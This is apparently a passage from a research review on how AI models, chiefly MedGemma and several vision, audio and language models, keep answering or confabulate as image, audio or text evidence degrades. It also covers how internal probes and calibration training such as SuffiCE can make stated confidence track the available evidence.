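On skin lesion images, MedGemma behaved like the observer that always answers. On retinal images, it looked like an observer that abstains too late. At level 4 it still answered 65% of the questions about retinal images, and 58% of those answers were wrong. On scans, it answered more questions correctly when given a black image than when given a very noisy one.

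### Where the boundary lies

The paper's "evidence boundary" is the first level at which the share of answers that are both correct and confident falls to the score of a model that always gives the same answer. In these samples that score is 25% for retinas, 18.5% for lesions and 50% for scans. At the boundary, MedGemma still answered between 16% and 100% of the questions:

| Images and damage | Boundary level | Still answers | Wrong | Wrong and confident |
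|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, noise | 4 | 65% | 38% | 17% |
| Retinas, blur | 7 | 16% | 9% | 1% |
| Skin lesions, noise | 3 | 100% | 64% | 9% |
| Skin lesions, blur | 5 | 100% | 65% | 17% |
| Scans, noise | 8 | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Scans, blur | 7 | 87% | 20% | 9% |

The evidence has not necessarily run out at the boundary, so the paper's label of "mirage" for every answer there, right or wrong, is too broad. On scans, 67% of all replies at the boundary were still correct. The share of confident correct answers had dropped partly because MedGemma had appropriately become less confident.

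The boundary also depends on how it is defined. Counting all correct answers, not just confident ones, moves the boundary for noisy skin lesions from level 3 to level 10. The lowest figure, 16% for blurred retinas, rises to 72% if the reference is the most common answer among all qualifying questions rather than in the balanced sample. Only the result for skin lesions holds under every definition, with at least 98% still answered.

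Confidence gave some warning of wrong answers at the boundary but less beyond it. On blurred lesions, 26% of the wrong answers at the boundary were confident, compared with more than three quarters across all levels from the boundary to the last one before black. MedGemma's confidence was low when the images gave partial evidence, then rose again as its replies settled on nearly the same answer for every image.

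### Following individual cases

Averages could hide what happens to a single image, so the researchers also sorted the cases into six paths:

| Path from clean to black | Retinas, noise | Retinas, blur | Lesions, noise | Lesions, blur | Scans, noise | Scans, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 32 |
| Becomes wrong and stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 204 | 233 | 27 | 20 |
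| Fails, then is correct again | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 42 | 47 |
| Becomes wrong, then abstains | 158 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Goes straight to abstaining | 86 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Switches back and forth | 12 | 49 | 78 | 49 | 6 | 12 |

As noise increased, MedGemma gave a wrong answer on 158 of the 256 retinal images before it settled on abstaining. The rise and fall of wrong answers therefore occurred within individual cases and not only in the average.

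The recoveries are weak evidence that MedGemma could read the degraded images. On a black image, it diagnosed every skin lesion as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch caused by sun damage, and the 64 lesions that "recovered" are the 64 that were actinic keratoses. On scans, excluding the black image cuts recoveries from 42 to 2 for noise and from 47 to 20 for blur. For most of the scans that MedGemma got right throughout, the correct answer was "No", which was also its usual reply to a black image.

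The retina result on black images is also weaker than it looks. All 256 cases used the same prompt and the same image, so the model computed the same logits each time and the 100% abstention rate rests on a single observation.

### Moving the abstention option

MedGemma abstained on 100% of the black retina images when the abstention option came last, as it did in the original order. The rate fell to 0% with the order reversed, which put that option first, and with the order rotated, which put it in the middle.

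When the answer options were reversed, MedGemma mostly kept choosing the same letter as before. F had meant abstaining but now meant a healthy retina, so a choice that had looked cautious would now mean reporting a healthy eye in a patient with advanced disease.

A preference for one letter doesn't explain all of these results. In the rotated order, MedGemma abstained on 91% of the retinal images at blur level 7, slightly more than in the original order, but it abstained on none of the black images.

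With the answer options in their original order, MedGemma abstained on all the black retina images and none of the clean ones, which in signal detection terms looks like almost perfect sensitivity to missing evidence. With the order reversed, it abstained on none of the black images and seems to have no sensitivity at all. A criterion calculated from either order alone would mix caution with a preference for a letter or position. Similarly, some Qwen models' apparent caution turned out to be a preference for the word "No".

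The order of the options can change the shape of the curves. In the original order, black retina images produced no wrong answers. In the reversed order, they all got the same diagnosis. At least 75% of those answers must be wrong, because the sample is split equally among healthy eyes and three grades of disease.

The order of the answer options also mattered for clean images. MedGemma answered every sampled case correctly and confidently in the original order, but in the reversed order it did so for only 86% of the retinas, 67% of the scans and 40% of the lesions. The sample was meant to contain cases that MedGemma could read reliably, but in some of them the right answer may just have matched a letter the model tends to choose. A study should therefore test clean images with several option orders before selecting cases, and keep using those orders at every level of degradation.

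### Why MedGemma kept answering

The wording of a question can supply part of an answer. To measure this, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, proposed the Prior Harnessing Index. As the MedGemma researchers calculated it, the index is

PHI = log P(answer | question, no image) − log P(answer | generic question, no image)

where the generic question is "What is the answer?" with the same options. For the radiology questions, the average PHI was 1.84, which means that the real wording typically made the right answer about six times as probable. At the boundary, MedGemma was more likely to keep answering questions with a high PHI, though the relation was modest (an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67).

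Damaging the question instead of the image produced little abstention. When the researchers replaced half the characters in the radiology questions with random letters, MedGemma abstained on 13% and answered 44% correctly. When they made the questions entirely unreadable by replacing every word with a row of X's, it abstained on only 3% and got 51% right, about what a coin toss would achieve on this sample.

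The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from MedGemma's internal activations whether it would answer or abstain at the boundary. With activations from the end of the prompt, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99. With activations from the clean image, it was 0.71 to 0.83, so something about each case made abstention more or less likely even before the image was degraded. The researchers used only the original option order, and on retinal images the classifier may partly have detected that MedGemma was about to output the letter F. They could not test the classifier on skin lesions because MedGemma almost never abstained there.

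### Adding supporting text

Researchers can control the amount of evidence more directly with text. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) gave a model four short pieces of text with each question and randomly varied how many supported the answer, from zero to three. Keeping the number of pieces constant separates the effect of evidence from the effect of length.

As the number of supporting pieces increased from zero to three, the share of questions the model answered rose by 37.5 percentage points, its accuracy on those questions rose by 45.6 points, and its hallucination rate fell by 17.6 points. The researchers assigned the number of supporting pieces at random, so this is good evidence that the support itself made the model more likely to answer and more reliable.

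The paper defines the hallucination rate as a share of answered questions, and the model answered many more questions, so the rate could fall without the model hallucinating on fewer questions overall. Suppose it first answered 40% of the questions and hallucinated on 40% of those, or 16% of all questions. If it then answered 77.5% and hallucinated on 22.4% of those, that would be about 17% of all questions. Plotting wrong answers as a share of all questions avoids this problem. The published changes compare only the two ends of the scale, so they don't show whether one supporting piece is worse than none.

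Chlon and colleagues also tested a rule for abstaining that compares an estimate of the available information with the amount needed for a target reliability. On 528 new questions, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that they had fine-tuned abstained on 24% and had a hallucination rate below 1%. Only 80.5% of its answers were correct, which is compatible with the low hallucination rate because the paper scores accuracy and hallucination by different tests. The rule used the correct label to estimate the available information. A chatbot deciding whether to answer doesn't have that label, so the result is little evidence about whether a model can judge for itself when to abstain.

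In ordinary use, search systems often find passages that are relevant but incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

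A stricter answering threshold might therefore help the larger models, which could use the evidence but answered too often without it. It would do less for the smaller models, which also failed when the evidence was there. Joren also found that insufficient text sometimes improves accuracy. A passage that says only when construction began might help a model recall the year the bridge opened, and a model required to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose that answer.

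### When nothing is supplied

If a user asks about an X-ray but forgets to attach it, the model should ask for it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested this with 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received each question with no image and no mention that it was missing. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they described details of the absent image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With added instructions like those benchmarks often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

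The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any image. It often replied that the result was normal or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including serious ones such as heart attack and melanoma. Because the diagnosis changed from one attempt to the next, repeated sampling should expose many of these confabulations, but it would not expose MedGemma's diagnosis of actinic keratosis, which stayed the same every time.

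On MedXpertQA, a set of expert medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and 44% without them. A correct answer without the image is not a confabulation by the definition used here, but the accompanying description of the image still has no basis.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present, and a more cautious strategy when told there is none. Their experiment doesn't establish the mechanism, but a guess rate measured with a "please guess" prompt may be too low for a psychometric curve whose other levels use the ordinary prompt.

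Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model can produce such replies either by working out an answer from the wording alone or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would not affect these representations. They have not tested this hypothesis by altering the representations.

### Speech models given noise

In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played recordings of noise to 11 speech models and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of the models scored below 9%. In a published example, GPT-4o-Audio reported a statement about rising tuition costs, and MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!"

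These scores may overstate how often the models confabulated. In the same example, Kimi-Audio replied "I don't know", which the paper lists as an error. Only Step-Audio-2's reply, "There is white noise", counted as correct. Llama-Omni2, the only model with a high score, got almost 100% on noise but only 13% when asked what a man or woman said in a recording with no such speaker.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) added noise to audio in steps. The accuracy of two open models held until the noise was as powerful as the original sound, then dropped sharply. In near-pure noise or silence, Audio Flamingo 3 often kept describing sounds, while Qwen2.5-Omni often replied that it could hear nothing. The evidence for this contrast is indirect. Another model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's reasoning on damaged audio matched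 its reasoning on clean audio. In silence, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.0 and Qwen2.5-Omni 2.4 on animal sounds, but they scored about the same on speakers' gender.

In speech recognition, researchers can measure confabulation more finely by counting the invented words. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Sound*, tested versions of Qwen2-Audio they had fine-tuned for transcription. In their baseline version, inserted words rose from 0.37% of the reference words on clean speech to 5.75% on meetings recorded by a distant microphone. They then replaced the speech with noise that had the same rhythm and loudness but no words. The output shrank by 85% to 90%, so the model mostly stopped transcribing.

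Without evidence, the model produced far less text, but all of it was invented. It made up about 1.5 words per recording for the distant microphone, compared with about 0.8 inserted words per real recording. For close microphones, the figures were 1.9 and 0.3.

### Is partial evidence worse than none?

The results conflict. On noisy retinal images, MedGemma gave the most wrong answers when the image was partly damaged and none when it was black. On noisy scans, wrong answers were slightly more common at noise level 10 than on a black image (30% against 25%). But on skin lesion images, wrong answers kept rising as the damage increased, and the speech recogniser invented the most words when no speech was left. In the benchmark that replaced video, sound and text, Gemini 2.5 stated unsupported facts in about 40% of cases when all three were replaced and about 10% when two were.

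Whether the model abstains on fully degraded input explains most of the conflict. If wrong answers are rare on clean input and the model abstains when no evidence remains, any errors at intermediate levels must form a peak. For the retinal images, the error rate on clean input was zero because the researchers selected only cases the model had answered correctly, and MedGemma's preference for the letter F probably brought the rate to zero on fully degraded input. The peak is real in those data, but it is weak evidence that partial information is especially likely to mislead a model.

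A stronger test would ask a model the same questions with none, some and all of the evidence, without selecting questions by whether the model answers them correctly on clean input. It would also vary the wording and position of the abstention option. If wrong answers were most common with partial evidence under every variation, and well above the rate a sensible threshold allows, a damaged document would be riskier for users than a missing one.

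### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, which such training emphasises.

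That average doesn't reveal whether reasoning models lost sensitivity or only became more biased towards answering. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports the second explanation, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation. In the test with replaced inputs, step-by-step reasoning made it less likely to abstain but hardly changed its d′. However, prompting a model to reason differs from training it to, and in that test reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to the human abstention rate.

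Part of the 2025 result also no longer holds for newer models. On the impossible engineering problems described earlier, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol abstained exactly when they should have. The older Opus 5 could also recognise impossible designs, but often didn't use that ability when asked for a full answer.

A model can find the contradiction in those engineering problems by calculation. When a passage has lost its key sentence, there is no contradiction to find, so the model has to notice that something is missing. Models that succeed on impossible designs therefore may not abstain on a truncated document.

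## Does the model register the loss internally, and can its confidence be trained to follow it?

When a model reports 90% confidence in its answer about an unreadable photograph, its internal signals may carry no trace of the missing evidence. Alternatively, those signals may still separate right answers from wrong ones, even though the reported confidence does not reflect them. In that case, a better method of reading those signals or more training could correct the reported confidence.

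### Two kinds of confidence about the same photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer-logit confidence, which is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. It tested two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways at three severities.

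Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its AUROC on clean photographs was 0.49, against 0.92 for answer-logit confidence. The damaged photographs gave these AUROCs, with stated confidence first:

| Damage | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Accuracy when severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 95% |
| Motion blur | No errors | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.96 | 93% |
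| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.95 | 92% |
| Glare | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 87% |
| Low light | 0.39 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 22% |

The sixth kind of damage, tilting, caused at most two errors at any severity.

Many of these values rest on very few errors. At 99% accuracy there is one wrong answer, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that this answer had lower confidence than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Ferdous calls the difference between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions, but the model made a single error in each of them. Bootstrapping only resamples that same error, so it can't show how a different one would have scored. The better evidence comes from severe glare, severe blur, severe shrinking and moderate low light, which produced 7 to 13 errors each. In those conditions, answer-logit confidence had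 an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

Both confidence signals failed under severe low light. Accuracy fell 77 points from its clean level, to 22%, while answer-logit confidence fell by only 6 points and stated confidence by only 3. The low AUROCs are expected, since guessing would achieve about the same accuracy, but confidence should have fallen much further.

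SmolVLM is the more informative case because it still got 42% right in severe low light. If it read some photographs perfectly and guessed on the rest, it read about 23% of them, and confidence that separated the two groups would have an AUROC of 0.77. Its answer-logit confidence reached 0.54 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.66). Its stated confidence could not be compared because SmolVLM gave a number in only one of 15 pilot attempts.

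For Qwen2-VL, the reporting explanation fits moderate damage but not the worst damage. The reporting fault may also come partly from the prompt, which included a sample reply with a confidence of 85.

### Why rescaling could not repair stated confidence

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence value by a constant T. Ferdous fitted T = 0.5 to Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on clean photographs, which turns 90% into 99%. Accuracy on those photographs was 99%, so ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, accuracy was 22%, so the same correction made the model more overconfident and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

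No single temperature could have worked, because the stated confidence was nearly the same in both conditions. Rescaling can correct confidence that is consistently too high, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged, as with the two imaginary forecasters in the first section. Raising the AUROC requires changing how the answers are ranked by confidence, which takes information about individual answers.

Rescaling works better when accuracy doesn't shift. In Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, and a flexible rescaling cut it to at most 0.032. The experiment used ordinary factual questions, and the input didn't change between fitting and testing.

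### A misplaced cut-off, a concealed signal or no signal

A signal can also reach the output without affecting the answer if the cut-off is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Qwen3-0.6B judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so it appeared completely insensitive to the difference.

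But the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a d′ of 1.72. The difference was above zero in all 1,200 cases. An unbiased observer with that d′ would be right in Φ(0.86), or about 81%, of cases. When the researchers moved the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

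Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states (its internal activations) as input. It reached an AUROC of 0.96. Comparing the probe with the logits distinguishes three situations:

- If the logits separate the cases but the answers don't, the cut-off is misplaced.
- If only the probe separates them, the output conceals the signal.
- If neither does, there is no readable signal to recover.

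Most of the "hidden knowledge" in this task was in the first situation. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the logits'. On a navigation task with four to six moves, the small model's logits reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no internal signal for the model's confidence to follow.

The same researchers found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. A probe that predicts correctness better than stated confidence does may therefore be relying on features any reader could see.

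### Typing errors in diffusion language models

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) looked for internal signals in diffusion language models given damaged text. These models start with blanks and fill in the tokens they are most confident about first, instead of writing from left to right. The study mainly used LLaDA-8B, with grade-school maths problems in which letters and digits had been swapped.

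At a typo rate of 0.15, accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, while average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. A probe could tell damaged problems from clean ones almost perfectly, so the hidden states registered the damage. However, the score from a damage detector of this kind separated correct from incorrect answers to damaged problems with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

Yadav and colleagues argue that a damage score can't reorder answers because it is the same for every possible answer to a question. But their AUROC compares answers to different questions, and a score that varies between questions can reorder those. A readout of the question alone reached 0.65. A likelier explanation for the detector's result is that the test damaged every question at the same rate, which left the detector little to distinguish. In an equal mix of clean and damaged questions, a perfect damage detector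 would reach an AUROC of 0.59, because the model gets more of the clean ones right.

A readout of the answer did better. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right. They fitted it once, on clean problems and problems with a typo rate of 0.15, and applied it unchanged to the other rates:

| Typo rate | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, readout |
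|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The readout had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence at every rate, though at the highest rate its lead was only slightly larger than chance would explain. The model's own confidence, in the left column, did not steadily lose ranking ability, since its AUROC was 0.67 both on clean text and at a rate of 0.30. The evidence that the readout is better is stronger than the evidence that typing errors ruin the ranking.

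The readout's advantage was larger on the 46% of problems where swapping characters left the numbers intact (0.73 against 0.55). The result therefore isn't explained by swaps that changed a number and made the original answer incorrect.

Temperature scaling again changed calibration alone. It cut ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 and left the AUROC at 0.575.

When fitted only on damaged problems, the readout reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for checking the answer against one extra sample and 0.84 for checking it against ten. The readout improved AUROC on five of 11 benchmarks and lowered it by 0.07 on one. It also raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.72 for Llama-3-8B, which writes from left to right, so the gap between hidden states and confidence isn't unique to diffusion models.

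### Low uncertainty in confabulated answers

Internal signals can also move in the wrong direction. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions with no passage, a correct one or a misleading one. They sampled 15 answers each time and calculated an uncertainty score for every token from its K largest logits:

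uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

Logits of 20 and 18 give 0.050, and logits of 40 and 30 give 0.028. The idea is that larger logits represent more evidence.

Uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, but it also stayed low or fell further when a misleading passage did the reverse. A threshold on the uncertainty score would therefore miss many of these confabulations.

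Low uncertainty may be a reasonable response to a false source, as with the altered date in the bridge passage. The measure also has problems. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the uncertainty score, although softmax gives the same probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the average of each answer's least uncertain tokens, and those tokens may not include the word that makes the answer wrong.

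Probes on hidden states predicted correctness better than token probabilities or P(true) did. Across three models and three question sets, the best probe beat the best other measure by 0.01 to 0.15 in AUROC, although picking the best of four kinds of probe favours the probes. The models answered without a passage in this test, so it doesn't establish that a probe would detect the confabulations that misleading passages cause.

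### A readable signal may not be a used one

A probe shows that information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer could often recover the right value on trials where the model gave a wrong one. The same caution applies to the classifier that predicted MedGemma's abstentions in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*.

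Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal signal by changing the signal and observing the output, as the steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B and FLIPACT did. Yadav and colleagues pushed LLaDA's hidden states in the direction their readout associates with correct answers. This slightly lowered the probability of the answer LLaDA had already given. When LLaDA generated its answers again under the same push, accuracy didn't change.

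Other experiments suggest that stated confidence depends on something other than evidence that the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the internal representation behind Gemma 4's stated confidence strongly predicted abstention but was almost unrelated to the representation of correctness. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing shares of models' written reasoning just before they stated their confidence. None of the vision-language models, including one trained for calibration, consistently relied on that reasoning.

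Training might connect the two signals if the model doesn't do so by itself. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a stated probability p with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. Training with this reward greatly lowered confidence in wrong answers without harming accuracy. But a model can earn much of this reward by learning which questions are hard, without responding to changes in the evidence for any one question.

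### Confidence that changes as much as success

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to respond to those changes. Their method, SuffiCE, starts from an evidence state, which is a question with some subset of its evidence. They had the model answer from each evidence state ten times and used the share of correct answers as that state's success rate. This rate measures how sufficient the evidence is for that particular model, whether or not a person would consider it complete.

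Confidence is measured before the model answers. The model is asked whether the information is sufficient and given two letters to choose from, A to answer now or S to seek more. The confidence c is the probability of A, calculated from the logits of those two letters.

Li and colleagues define evidence-state calibration by two demands. Among all states with confidence c, the average success rate should be c. And between any two states s and t of the same question, confidence should change by as much as the success probability p does:

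c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s)

The first demand is ordinary calibration. To show why it isn't enough, the researchers split the squared error into two parts. For a question with m evidence states,

average of (c − p)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ δₛₜ²

where c̄ and p̄ are the question's averages and δₛₜ is the change in confidence minus the change in success. The sum covers all ordered pairs of states.

Suppose a model can name the bridge's opening year 10% of the time without the key sentence and 90% of the time with it. Here are two possible patterns of confidence:

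| | Success | Constant confidence | Confidence 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentence missing | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Key sentence present | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Error in the average | | 0 | 0.01 |
| Error in the change | | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The constant 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated because the model is right half the time, but it doesn't vary with the evidence, and its squared error is 16 times that of the other pattern. No rescaling can correct this, whereas subtracting 10 points would completely correct the other pattern.

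Training minimises

loss = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

where p̂ is the measured success rate. If p̂ is 0.3, the loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.3 and 1.64 at 0.9. On average, the loss is lowest when c equals the true success probability in every state. The mean squared error is never more than half the loss in excess of that minimum, so reducing the loss limits both parts of the error at once.

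### Which gains are rescaling and which are reordering?

Li and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models on two sets of medical cases and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from three paragraphs. On MuSiQue, they replaced the paragraphs they removed with irrelevant ones, so the model couldn't tell from the number of paragraphs whether any had been removed, except when it saw only the question.

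They compared SuffiCE with the same A-or-S confidence before training, with stated confidence and with Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and a shift to the log-odds, so here it can only rescale the untrained confidence. The Brier score in this study is the mean squared difference between confidence and the measured success rate. These are the results on MuSiQue:

| Model | Brier, untrained | Brier, Platt | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained and Platt | AUROC, SuffiCE |
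|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.779 | 0.818 |

Rescaling confidence with Platt scaling alone achieves between 66% and 84% of SuffiCE's improvement in Brier score here. The rise in AUROC comes entirely from changes in how cases are ranked by confidence. It was largest for Kimi on real hospital admissions, from 0.69 to 0.84, and smallest for Qwen3.5-4B on exam cases, where a rise from 0.763 to 0.773 is within the variation between training runs.

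Stated confidence was usually no better than the untrained logits. On MuSiQue, its AUROC was 0.72 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.60 for Qwen3.5-4B.

AUROC pools all questions, so a model could raise it just by learning which questions are hard. Another measure therefore correlates changes in confidence with changes in success within each question. For Qwen3.8-27B on MuSiQue, this correlation was 0.27 before training, 0.42 with Platt scaling and 0.72 with SuffiCE.

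Some MuSiQue questions form a chain, in which each paragraph supplies what the next step needs. With only the first two of the three paragraphs, answers were right 6% of the time. Confidence was 71% without training and 16% with SuffiCE. The untrained confidence rose as if each paragraph were progress toward an answer. Training only on complete evidence gave smaller gains. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, it raised the AUROC to 0.79, while training on all the evidence states raised it to 0.83.

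The original, frozen model gave all the answers, so SuffiCE did not improve their accuracy. In signal detection terms, the reordering is a gain in type 2 sensitivity.

This doesn't prove that the untrained model had already registered the missing evidence, because SuffiCE changes the model's weights and may have taught it something new. Self-knowledge also seems less important in light of another experiment, in which Qwen3.8-27B was trained to predict Kimi's success rates and its Brier scores were as good as or better than those of Kimi trained to predict its own. Much of what SuffiCE teaches is probably which evidence makes a question answerable, and another model can learn that too.

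### Training on damage and training on success

Researchers have also trained confidence to fall as images get worse. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) covered the important regions of pictures in five steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's confidence moved the wrong way in 44% of adjacent steps, where chance would give 50%. A small added predictor, trained on whether answers were right, reduced this to 33%, and also training it on the order of the steps reduced it to 30%. On blurred images, which the predictor had not seen in training, the training on step order reduced the rate from 45% to 40%.

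*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and requires confidence to drop more when corruption is more severe. This target is right only if accuracy also falls. Qwen2-VL was still 95% correct on Ferdous's severely compressed photographs, so a model that learned to lose confidence with every increase in compression would become underconfident. SuffiCE avoids this by using measured success as its target, which requires ten graded answers for every evidence state.

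Neither approach guarantees that the result will transfer. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), a probe trained on artificial descriptions of whether an agent's last action had worked reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on descriptions of real phone screens. Li and colleagues tested transfer between their two medical sets with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC: untrained | Transferred | Trained on the test set's own kind of case | Brier: untrained | Transferred |
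|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Exam cases | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.268 | 0.189 |
| Exam cases | Hospital admissions | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.124 | 0.167 |

A little under half of the reordering gain carried over in each direction between exam cases and hospital admissions. The level of confidence didn't carry over, because it stayed close to the success rate on the training cases. The model trained on the harder exam cases was too cautious about the hospital admissions, and its Brier score there was worse than before training. A developer could reuse part of the learned ranking on new material, but would need graded answers from that material to set the answering threshold.
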